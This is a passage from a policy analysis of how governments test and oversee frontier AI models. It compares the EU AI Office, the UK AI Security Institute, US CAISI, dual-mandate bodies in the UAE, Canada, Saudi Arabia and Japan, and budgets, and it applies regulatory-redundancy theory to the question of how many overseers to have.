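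National authorities will check most recruitment and medical software under the AI Act, so the 36 officials in Brussels are not its only enforcers. Their own task is narrower because few companies make the most advanced models. They could read a great deal of documentation from five or ten developers, but they would find it much harder to evaluate several new models at once, especially if each company released updates every few weeks. The Commission can bring in independent experts, but the unit's staff must still choose the tests, check the results and defend them against the company's lawyers.

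The UK institute has the opposite problem. On its website, the AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The page is undated and still places the institute in the science department, which it has since left, but Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), gave a similar figure in October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. The institute therefore has nearly three times as many technical staff as the EU has people in its evaluation unit.

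The UK institute also advertises "priority access to top models", but companies grant that access voluntarily. If a company refuses, the institute can publish its concerns, tell ministers or warn allied governments, but it would have less to report without having tested the model. The inspection clause that ministers tabled in October could change this.

In the hospital example, the British testers might find the problem before release if the developer gave them access, and the developer might fix it voluntarily. The EU might learn about the problem later, but it could make an unwilling developer act. Legal power alone doesn't determine what testing achieves in practice, because a willing developer can get more from a skilled tester than a hostile one can from a legal order.

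Narayan cited the factory inspectorate that Britain created in 1833 to argue that a government needs expert institutions as well as laws. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors were responsible for thousands of mills.

The comparison fits the EU better than it fits his own institute. There were too few inspectors in 1833, but the law let them enter a factory without the owner's consent. The EU AI Office also has strong powers and few staff. The UK institute has expert inspectors, but they need the owner's permission. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which suggests the British government knows about this weakness.

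### How much money the institutes have

AI budgets are easy to misread because governments often announce large totals that cover several years, as with the UK institute's funding. The table converts all British sums at the rate used in the Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in October 2026, which put £120 million at $161 million. It converts the Australian figure at the exchange rate at the time of the announcement.

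| Body and announcement | Sum | US dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, initial funding, 2023 | £100 million | $134 million | Start-up total, not an annual budget |
| UK institute, June 2025 Spending Review | £240 million | $322 million | Part of a plan that runs from 2026–27 to 2029–30 |
| UK institute, October 2026 | £120 million extra | $161 million | Not stated in the announcement |
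| Australian institute, November 2025 | A$29.9 million | About $19 million | Not stated in the blog's account |

The £240 million comes from the government's £2 billion AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reports that the plan covers the four financial years from 2026–27. An even split would give the institute £60 million a year, or about $80 million.

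The most recent increase is harder to turn into an annual figure because HM Treasury gave no period for it. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, the Treasury promises "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute, for testing, research and technical standards. The same announcement does give an annual rate for work on how AI will change jobs, at £10 million "per year".

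The institute's annual budget depends heavily on the period the extra £120 million covers, which is not stated. Assuming the earlier money is spread evenly, the budget would rise by £40 million a year to about £100 million ($134 million) if the extra money covers the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30. If the government spends it all in one year, the budget for that year would be about £180 million ($240 million). In either case, the increase equals half of the whole 2025 settlement, but the institute does not receive an extra £120 million every year.

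Australia's institute is much smaller. Even if the A$29.9 million were for a single year, it would be about a quarter of what the UK institute can expect annually from the 2025 settlement alone. The blog hey.paris lists the subjects in the Australian institute's job advertisements, including chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, hacking, loss of control and manipulation of information, and calls that a broad remit for the money. Australia also has no major frontier developer, so its institute has to examine models that companies build and often release elsewhere first. A small institute could reasonably concentrate on risks specific to Australia and use British tests for the rest.

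National AI budgets cover much more than these bodies. Singapore committed S$1 billion to AI over five years, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, but this is for the whole national effort, not for its AI Safety Institute. In Britain, the institute's £240 million was 12% of the AI plan's funding. Most of the rest was for other purposes, including computing capacity and up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies.

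### Compared with the developers

The UK institute's annual budget of $80 million would pay for 14 training runs like the one that produced V3, a frontier model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the run used 2.788 million hours of processor time, which would cost about $5.6 million at its assumed rental price of two dollars an hour.

But this figure excludes most of what a developer spends, including salaries, earlier research, failed experiments and hardware purchases, and DeepSeek's run was unusually cheap for a model of its quality. Investment across the industry gives a better sense of scale. Private investors put $109.1 billion into AI in the United States in 2024, according to Prabhakar and colleagues, which is more than 1,300 times the institute's annual budget. The British total was $4.5 billion, about 56 times the budget. Both sums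 are investments in many companies, not one developer's annual spending, but they show that a developer can raise salaries and buy more computing power on a scale that no testing institute can match.

An institute does not need to match that spending, because testing a finished model costs far less than creating it. It needs enough skilled people to notice a dangerous ability, enough computing power to repeat the tests, and access to the model without its usual safeguards. Extra money can pay for staff and computers, but it does not help if the developer refuses access.

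The Treasury's October announcement includes an example of this dependence. The government will put £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits may cost the companies much less than their face value, because developers set their own prices. Still, the companies' nominal contribution could be twice the government's, and the lab would rely on their models to do its work.

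## Are the new bodies built to oversee AI or to promote it?

Under its AI plan, the British government funds both the AI Security Institute and a unit that supports British AI companies, but keeps them in separate organisations. Many governments instead give one body a dual mandate to help the AI industry grow and to protect the public from it. Of the coordinating bodies in the United Arab Emirates, Canada, Saudi Arabia and Japan, only the Saudi one has a record of regulating companies, and it also builds AI itself.

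### How a dual mandate weakens oversight

Suppose a minister judges an agency each year by how much AI investment it has attracted. The agency finds a serious fault in a model whose developer may open an office in the country. If the agency orders a fix, it may lose the investment, and the minister will notice. If it does nothing, harm may never occur, or may occur years later when someone else runs the agency. Oversight can suffer this way without any corruption, because the minister can easily count investment but can't see the accidents that the agency prevented.

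A regulator responsible only for safety has a reason to refuse too much, because people blame it for accidents but rarely for useful products that never appear. Defenders of dual mandates argue that a body responsible for both safety and promotion can weigh them against each other. That works if the body does so openly and outsiders can challenge the result. Otherwise, officials can privately favour whichever goal their minister measures.

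### The Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission had the best-known dual mandate. Congress created it in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and keeping it safe.

Two years later, a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, south of Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers reported that they did not have enough evidence that the design could run safely there. The commissioners issued a construction permit anyway. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, but the accident did not harm the public.

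By the early 1970s, the argument had moved to emergency cooling systems, which stop a reactor core from melting if it loses its normal coolant. Some of the commission's own researchers testified at public hearings that its rules for these systems rested on weak evidence. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, while research and promotion went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

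Safety was only part of the motive for the split. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon also wanted an agency that could concentrate on energy research. The split did not end the dispute. The presidential commission that investigated the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the NRC. Later critics complained that the NRC was too cautious, and in 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

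The Atomic Energy Commission is a weak comparison for most AI bodies, for two reasons. The Commission could refuse a licence, so its bias affected decisions about reactors, and most AI bodies have no such power. If a council that only advises leans towards industry, it skews the advice ministers receive, but they can get other advice.

The US government also invented nuclear power and owned the fuel, so the commission was partly defending its own project. Private companies, by contrast, develop most frontier AI, and governments court them because they could invest elsewhere. The pressure to be lenient therefore comes from outside the agency, and moving promotion to a different office would not remove it. An independent safety regulator would still face pressure from the finance minister when a large developer threatened to leave.

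### Four coordinating bodies

The UAE announced its Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data in June 2026. Ata reports in *UAE creates Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* that it answers to the Cabinet and is led by Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI. Its tasks include both writing AI legislation and advancing the national AI strategy to "increase the sector's contribution to the national economy". Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister, said the purpose was to make government "more efficient, flexible and proactive".

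The UAE built the authority by merging the national AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator and the Emirates Data Office. The merger should make it clearer who is responsible for AI policy. But the government had created the Data Office in 2021 to oversee the protection of personal data, and a body with an economic target now does that job. If a profitable AI service misuses personal data, the same leaders will have to consider both the complaint and the economic target.

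Canada's National Council on Artificial Intelligence has a similar mixture of goals but no power. The Prime Minister asked it to advise on "accelerating adoption, fostering national champions, and building sovereign AI infrastructure". Its members will also advise on "making AI safer, protecting our democracy" and sharing the benefits of AI. In the same announcement, the government lists competitiveness, adoption, government transformation, talent, research and infrastructure as the goals that the council's work will support, but does not list safety.

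The council's 13 members reflect the same balance. Yoshua Bengio and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield work on the risks and governance of AI. Jordan Jacobs co-founded Radical Ventures, which invested in Cohere, Canada's best-known developer of language models. Including investors makes sense if the government wants to know what companies need, and Bengio will probably speak up about safety. But the council doesn't have to publish dissenting views, so the public may not find out who won an argument.

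The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) is the closest of the four to the Atomic Energy Commission. A royal order created it in 2019 as the competent authority for regulating and developing data and AI. Its 2020 national strategy set targets for 2030 that included 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment and 20,000 trained specialists. Its researchers built ALLaM, an Arabic language model. SDAIA also enforces the country's personal data law, under which companies can be fined up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million). Because it promotes, develops and regulates AI, it could have to decide whether one of its own models broke that law.

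Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters, established in September 2025 under the AI Promotion Act, is led by the prime minister and includes every cabinet minister. The act's full title, the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, emphasizes promotion. The headquarters drafts a national AI plan and coordinates the ministries that carry it out. The act also allows the government to study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, but it leaves punishment to older laws on matters such as privacy and copyright.

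| Body | Promotion | Coordination | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE Federal Authority | Raises AI's share of the economy and spreads AI agents in government | Aligns federal and local bodies and manages government data platforms | Drafts AI legislation and takes over the Data Office's privacy role |
| Canada's National Council | Advises on adoption, national champions and infrastructure | Connects public and private organisations | Advises on safety |
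| Saudi Arabia's SDAIA | Pursues investment targets and develops AI | Sets data policy across government | Enforces the personal data law |
| Japan's AI Strategic Headquarters | Plans research and wider use of AI | Brings all ministers together | Plans guidance on risks, without penalties |

None of the four has a stated duty to test frontier models or the power to block one. Their oversight work mostly concerns personal data and the government's own systems. They were never meant to oversee frontier models, so it would be wrong to count them as a weakened form of that oversight. The danger is that a government may cite such a body when asked who is checking the most advanced models.

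The same mixture exists in bodies with stronger powers. The European Commission's 2024 structure for the EU AI Office had two units for regulation and safety and three for research, innovation and socially useful AI. South Korea's science ministry also both oversees and promotes AI. Its grace period on fines may simply be good administration, since companies need time to adapt to a new law, but an agency worried about scaring off investors would have made the same choice.

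### The United States, 2023 to 2026

The US record shows that a new administration can redirect an AI body that rests on executive decisions. In November 2023, the Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute, inside a standards agency of the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024 that gave the institute access to their models before and after release. Donald Trump revoked the Biden order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025. About five months later, the commerce secretary turned the institute into the more industry-friendly US CAISI.

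US CAISI gained access to more developers after that change made it friendlier to industry. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let US officials evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). US CAISI coordinates the reviews, which cover cybersecurity, misuse and national security. Companies may be more willing to share models with a tester that supports them, which would be an advantage of a dual mandate. They may equally have agreed because models had become more dangerous and the White House was paying more attention.

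The system then became less transparent. In June, Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Leading developers accepted it at a White House meeting in early August, but the administration did not plan to publish it, Fortune reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public could not see which models it covered or the thresholds for including them. Smaller developers complained because they had to guess at rules their larger competitors had seen.

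Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, asked Trump to release the text of the White House AI framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected in particular to a confidential process that gave the government priority access to frontier models. A week later, ARI (2026) and a broad group of organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders calling for government, rather than AI companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", with compulsory independent audits.

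The White House chose a voluntary pledge. On 29 September, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. (Other reports name SpaceX, which owns xAI.) Microsoft, which had agreed to the tests in May, is not among them. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). They set no dates. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

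Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, and it also has a dual mandate. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that the group is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States continues to lead the world in AI, and to manage the government's contacts with consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. That description puts leadership in AI first and does not explicitly include preventing harm.

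The Force has done more about safety than its brief implies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that its leaders warned companies in mid-October that late notification of incidents "will not be tolerated". Emil Michael, a Pentagon official and one of the Force's vice-chairs, is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). But the first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which leaves unclear what happens to a company that breaks it.

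#### Could the industry regulate itself?

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may allow AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. An industry runs and pays for such a body, which sets standards for its members.

Clayton knows the model well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets. A self-regulatory organisation called FINRA supervises stockbrokers in those markets and can fine them or expel them from the business. But its power depends on federal law, which requires brokers to join and gives the SEC authority over FINRA's rules and decisions.

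After the Three Mile Island accident, US nuclear utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares the results confidentially with their owners. Utilities take its criticism seriously partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. An AI version would currently have no comparable regulator to back it. A developer that disliked the standards could leave, and the remaining members would have a reason to weaken the standards so that others stayed.

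#### Deadlines without penalties

In early December, the Force persuaded the six companies to add dates to their September promises. By 31 December, they are to form safety teams, hire auditors and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Stan reports a softer commitment that each company will "aim to" convene an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The Force's 120 days end on 12 February, so its members should know whether the companies met the deadlines before they decide what to recommend.

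Fixed dates make it easier to embarrass a company that does nothing. But each company hires its own auditor, and the pledges set no common standard for what auditors must examine, so a narrow audit could meet the deadline as easily as a thorough one.

#### Three bills for a regulator

Legislation has moved more slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a prominent proposal from July, would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

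*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals that Congress had by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the summer.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in a revised version from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
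- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for some unintended harms. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Hashim and colleagues think that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, companies now face something close to a licensing system, but without published criteria or a right of appeal. A statute would restrict the government as well as the companies, because officials would have to give legal reasons for blocking a model.

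Putting an AI regulator in the Commerce Department would bring back the dual mandate, because federal law requires the department to "foster, promote, and develop the foreign and domestic commerce" of the United States. The regulator would answer to someone whose job is to help American business. It could still be effective, since the department already enforces export controls that cost American chipmakers sales. Congress could also protect the regulator by giving its head a fixed term and requiring it to publish its findings. A separate agency would be more independent, but it would take longer to build and would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts as US CAISI.

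#### Do executive bodies last?

The US government has kept its testing team since 2023, but has changed the team's name and purpose and added new bodies around it. It has abolished some other bodies created by the executive branch. The Department of Homeland Security set up an AI Safety and Security Board in April 2024, with the heads of several leading developers among its members, and ended it nine months later when the new administration dismissed all the department's advisory committees.

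A technical team that does useful work can survive a change of president, but an advisory board can be abolished in a day. The mandates of both depend on whoever is in office. A mandate set by statute is harder to change, even when it is a bad one. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its conflicting duties for 20 years, in part because separating them took an act of Congress.

### Where commitments outrun institutions

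A different problem is that many governments have adopted AI principles without an organisation that can carry them out. The widest evidence comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, in which the Global Center on AI Governance found that 164 of 215 recent AI frameworks were non-binding. When a framework covered one of the index's topics, it was non-binding in 78% of cases in the Global South, compared with 42% in the Global North.

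Coverage has nevertheless grown quickly. The average country in the Global South had frameworks on 2.5 of the index's topics in the first edition and 4.7 in the second. This number can rise without any government hiring inspectors.

Africa has the lowest average score of any region, 22 out of 100 against 35 worldwide. Its governments have written most about the ethics and sustainability of AI, but only about a fifth of those frameworks show signs of implementation, compared with about two-thirds of those on labour and skills. Training programmes are easier to start than oversight because they need a budget and teachers but no power over companies, and they suit governments that want growth.

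The centre reports that 21% of African framework cases are legally enforceable, while Le360's *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) puts fully binding coverage at 4.68%. The two index figures differ because the 21% covers only topics on which a country has a framework, while the lower figure also includes the 79.5% of topics with none. According to Le360, the report treats weak institutional capacity as the main obstacle, with too few specialists to assess systems or check compliance even where rules exist.

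Nigeria has the highest score in Africa, 45.93, and is one of five African countries that recently adopted measures on AI safety. But according to Media Rights Agenda's *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*, the findings are expected to strengthen calls for comprehensive AI legislation and stronger institutions. A 2007 law requires the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), the federal agency that has led on AI policy, both to develop information technology and to regulate its use.

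Costa Rica scores 52.3 on the index, almost level with the United States at 53.34, and adopted a national AI strategy in October 2024. Yet in the OECD survey, which ended that December, it was one of the six members without a public body for AI oversight or ethical advice. The government may have created one before the index closed in September 2025. Latvia, ranked ninth in the world on the index, also had no such body in the OECD survey.

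These results partly reflect the limits of the index, which assesses implementation but can still give a country a good score mainly for policy on paper. The Kyrgyz Republic scores higher than South Korea, Singapore and China, all of which have more experience testing or regulating AI models. The index can help identify gaps between policy and practice within a country, but a high rank does not show that anyone there could examine a frontier model.

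### Can promotion lead to regulation?

People who support coordinating bodies reply that a country that waits for a perfectly independent authority may get nothing in the meantime. They argue that staff who spend five years promoting AI learn how companies work, which experts to trust and where existing laws fail. When parliament later wants a regulator, some of the people it needs are already in public service.

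Nigeria moved data protection oversight out of an agency that also promoted technology. The National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), whose main job was to develop the technology sector, issued the country's first detailed data protection regulation in 2019. In 2022 the government gave this work to a separate bureau, whose first head, Vincent Olatunji, came from NITDA. A 2023 law turned the bureau into a commission with its own powers, and in 2025 the commission fined Meta $32.8 million.

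The US nuclear case follows a similar pattern. The NRC inherited its regulatory staff from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975. Their technical knowledge was an asset, but the Three Mile Island investigators found that some of them had brought the old attitudes with them.

In AI, the EU is the clearest case of a move from promotion to binding rules. In 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 outside experts to advise it on AI, as part of a strategy that also aimed to increase investment. The experts published ethics guidelines in 2019, and the Commission drew on them when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. The Act gave the AI Office its powers to fine developers, but the experts themselves did not become regulators. South Korea also moved from promotion to binding rules, though there the ministry that had promoted AI became the enforcer.

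Canada set up an advisory council in 2019 but has not followed this path. In 2022 the government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, with an AI and data commissioner to help enforce it. Critics objected that the commissioner would work under the industry minister, whose job included promoting AI companies. The bill was still in committee when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, so it lapsed. The council that followed in October 2026 has better-known members, but Canada still has no AI authority.

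## When does adding a regulator improve oversight?

Adding a regulator improves oversight when the new body makes different mistakes from the old one, brings its own staff and money, and knows who acts first in an emergency. Otherwise it can make oversight worse. Political scientists and lawyers worked out these conditions over four decades by studying regulatory overlap, in which two or more bodies have authority over the same conduct. Their examples are aircraft, food inspection and nuclear guards, but the same reasoning applies to AI agencies.

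### The case for duplication

Most academic writing on government treats duplication as waste, and Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* still described that as the dominant position in 2011. The political scientist Martin Landau had argued against it in 1969. He began with a flight on which his airliner's rudder failed and the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are "very redundant", meaning they have more parts than they need when everything works.

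In *Parallel Systems*, quoted on the blog Farnam Street, Jonathan Bendor uses car brakes to show how redundancy reduces risk. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together only one time in 100. A third circuit cuts the risk of total failure to one in 1,000.

Landau also argued that duplication helps a government learn. Officials rarely know in advance which policy will work, so every plan is an experiment and needs something to compare it with. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), a blog post on defence procurement, quotes his conclusion that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. He wanted agencies to pursue competing strategies separately and simultaneously.

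This argument suits AI testing because the tests are immature. If a country's only institute finds nothing dangerous in a model, ministers can't tell whether the model is safe or the tests are poor. A second team with different methods would give them a way to find out.

### Two inspectors

Suppose an inspector catches 60% of violations. A second inspector, equally good and fully independent, catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed, so together they catch 84%.

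Engineers have found that duplicate parts rarely fail independently. Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004), in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, point out that such parts often face the same external stresses, so they tend to fail together. A spare part still usually helps, but by less than it would if failures were independent. According to *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, no number of spares can push the risk of failure below the risk of an event that disables them all.

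A second inspector adds less if a company withholds the same documents from both. Suppose this hides 30% of violations. If each inspector still catches 60% of all violations, together they catch about 69%, rather than the 84% they would catch if their misses were independent. Adding more inspectors could not raise the total above 70%.

Two AI institutes that rely on voluntary access can examine only what developers agree to share, however different their staff and methods. They may also miss the same faults if they use the same software and test questions.

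Each inspector may also work less hard because the other exists. If the two are again independent but each now catches only 35%, together they catch about 58%, fewer than one diligent inspector. Two inspectors can each become a good deal less diligent and still catch more than one diligent inspector, as long as each catches more than about 37%, but they cost twice as much.

### Why overseers relax

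After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, explains the three mechanisms behind the warning. Each extra guard might secretly work for the attackers. Guards may shirk because they expect a colleague to respond. People may take more risks because they feel well protected.

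Ghaffarzadegan simulated a site whose managers hire guards whenever security falls below a target. With reliable guards, hiring closed the gap. He then let the risk of infiltration rise with the number of guards while keeping the managers' ability to supervise them fixed. Security improved at first but began to fall before reaching the target. Shirking made the decline worse, while overconfidence did not cause a decline by itself. The result depends on the assumption that supervision doesn't grow with the guard force, and some specialists thought Sagan had exaggerated the danger. But Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed with Sagan that guards differ from spare engine parts because they affect one another's performance.

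In AI oversight, the equivalent of infiltration is a leak, because each additional body that holds an unreleased model, or a list of its weaknesses, gives thieves another target.

In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) used game theory to study shirking. In his model, a political leader chooses how many agencies to give a task, and each agency, whose goals may differ from the leader's, decides how hard to work or what policy to pursue. Earlier work treated an agency's chance of failure as fixed, like that of a brake circuit, but in Ting's model it depends on what the other agencies do.

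If the agencies share the leader's goal, each benefits when another does the job and is tempted to leave the work to the others, so several agencies can achieve less than one. If they don't share the goal, they would volunteer less effort anyway, so less is lost this way, and duplication can bring the result closer to what the leader wants. Duplication is less useful if even one agency's view is fairly close to the leader's.

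A minister who already has a committed safety institute would gain little from adding a similar one. The case for another body is stronger when the existing one favours industry, as a body with a dual mandate might.

Ting also found that a leader may not need a second agency if he can threaten to take the job away from the first. Ministers can make that threat to most AI safety institutes, which have no founding statute. But the threat improves oversight only if ministers want strict oversight and can recognise poor work, which is hard when a missed fault in a model may stay hidden for years.

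### Overlaps and gaps

A law that divides authority among agencies can also leave part of a field uncovered. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, calls this "underlap" and notes that researchers have studied it much less than overlap. He asks whether a legislature gives authority to one agency or several, and whether that authority covers the whole field. The two choices are separate, so a government can have three bodies testing chatbots and none responsible for models that developers use only internally.

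Gersen suggests that a legislature might leave the boundaries between agencies vague on purpose, so that agencies wanting more territory would build expertise in the disputed area to claim it. The risk is that agencies would race for the territory and the fastest would win it, even if another were better.

The idea also depends on agencies wanting more territory, and Gersen reports that the evidence for this is mixed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) insisted in a case decided in 2007 that it had no authority over greenhouse gases. For many years, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said the same about tobacco. An agency may prefer to avoid a subject that would bring it powerful enemies, as policing the largest AI developers easily could. If agencies did avoid it, vague boundaries between them would leave a gap in oversight instead of leading them to compete for authority.

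Overlap also makes it harder to assign blame. Gersen notes that politicians often see only whether the whole system succeeded or failed, not which agency did the work. If three agencies had reviewed a model before it caused an accident, each could blame the other two.

### Sharing authority

The law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi think that "redundancy" is a misleading word because agencies with overlapping authority rarely do exactly the same thing. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, distinguish four arrangements:

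- Two agencies do essentially the same job, as the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) do in competition law.
- Several agencies regulate different parts of one field. Fifteen federal agencies have a role in American food safety, with the FDA covering most food and the Department of Agriculture covering meat and poultry.
- Agencies with different missions have to cooperate, as border police and park managers do on public land along the border.
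- Every agency must approve a project, such as a power line across federal land, so any one of them can stop it.

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging the agencies, the obvious remedy, often works. The Department of Homeland Security absorbed functions from more than 40 agencies after 2001, yet disputes over who investigated drug trafficking continued. A merger can simply move disputes inside a single agency, and it removes any independent check that the separate agencies provided.

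They prefer coordination, and their best example is a joint rule for cars by the EPA, which regulates emissions, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates fuel economy. The two agencies formed joint technical teams, pooled their data and examined each other's methods. The highway agency revised parts of its model in light of EPA research, but each agency kept its own model. The agencies shared information but could still disagree, which is close to what Landau wanted.

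Coordination takes staff time, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents greater harm from conflicting rules or missed problems. It also needs agencies that are willing to cooperate. When they refuse, someone above them has to settle the dispute. Otherwise, companies can play one agency off against another, as some banks reportedly did around the 2008 financial crisis.

### Splitting a fixed budget

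The two inspectors each had a full salary, but governments often have to divide a fixed amount of money and expertise. Every new body needs a director, lawyers, secure computers and an office before it can test anything.

As a second illustration, let the share of faults that the bodies detect be

1 − exp(−k(B − nF))

where B is the total budget, n is the number of bodies, F is the fixed cost of running each one, and k measures how much each unit of remaining money achieves. Set k at 0.1, B at 10 and F at 2. Each unit spent on testing then cuts the share of missed faults by about a tenth.

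| Number of bodies | Left for testing | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 55% |
| 2 | 6 | 45% |
| 3 | 4 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 18% |

The formula favors the extra bodies because it assumes they are fully independent and never shirk. With two bodies, each has 3 units for testing and detects 26% of faults, and together they detect 45%. They still do worse than one body because they pay the fixed cost twice.

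The result changes if the new body brings new money. Detection stays the same if the new body adds 2 units, just enough to cover its own fixed cost, and rises if it adds more. If it doubles the total budget to 20, the two bodies detect 80%, but one body with all 20 units would detect 83%. The case for a second body therefore depends on benefits that the formula leaves out. It might catch faults that the first would never find at any size, or attract money and staff that the first could not.

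A second regulator might also survive if politicians silenced the first. Suppose each body in the original example has a one-in-five chance of being silenced in any year, independently of the other. The chance that nobody is checking falls from 20% with one body to 4% with two. Average detection is still lower with two, 37% compared with 44%. Splitting oversight is worthwhile only if a year with none would be especially harmful, for example because developers would take advantage of it.

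#### Minimum useful size

The formula also assumes that a small team detects a small share of faults, but a team below a certain size may not be able to test a frontier model at all. Testing requires specialists in hacking, biology and machine learning, plus engineers who can run the model at scale.

Suppose that a proper test of an AI model takes 30 people and a government has 40. One team could run the test, but if the government splits the staff into two bodies of 20, neither could. The figure of 30 is invented, and the real minimum depends on the model and on how much of the work software can do. The problem is most serious for small countries, and for large ones that divide their experts among several departments.

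Several regulators could instead rely on one shared laboratory. That solves the problem of size but gives up independence, because a mistake by the laboratory would mislead all of them.

### What to look for in a new body

Two bodies are less independent if a single decision could disable both. The White House request that shut the UK institute out for 17 days would probably also have shut out a second British institute that relied on the same voluntary access. Independent judgement also requires each team to reach its conclusion before it sees the other's. Teams can share testing software to save money as long as each chooses some of its own tests.

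Budgets and job advertisements show whether a new body adds resources or takes them from an older one. A new body that can't hire from outside government can do more good by covering a neglected subject than by repeating existing tests.

The bodies also need a named lead. Because the Commission has the exclusive role over general-purpose models, developers and national regulators know who must act. The US order of June 2026 gives less certainty because it assigns responsibility jointly to three departments. A lead should control the response to a problem, but not what the other bodies find or publish, so that they don't repeat its mistakes.

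### Finding a fault is not enough

This arithmetic covers only detection. Critics can fairly object that an overseer also has to decide what to do about a fault and make the developer do it. Extra regulators affect these later steps differently.

Two independent regulators might each recognise 60% of dangerous models and wrongly judge 10% of safe models to be dangerous. The outcome depends on how the law combines their decisions.

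| Rule | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator decides | 60% | 10% |
| Either of two can block | 84% | 19% |
| Both must agree to block | 36% | 1% |

A second regulator therefore strengthens oversight under one rule and weakens it under the other. The stronger rule also stops more safe products, a drawback that detection figures don't measure. Freeman and Rossi add that companies usually find two agencies harder to capture than one, unless both must agree before the government can act, because a company then needs to win over only one of them.

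Adding a body with a different power can achieve more than adding a second body with the same one. For example, if a tester finds 80% of faults and developers voluntarily fix half of those, 40% of all faults are fixed. A second, equally good and independent tester would raise detection to 96% and the share fixed to 48%. If the new body were instead an authority that could force developers to fix 90% of the faults the first tester found, the share fixed would rise to 72%.

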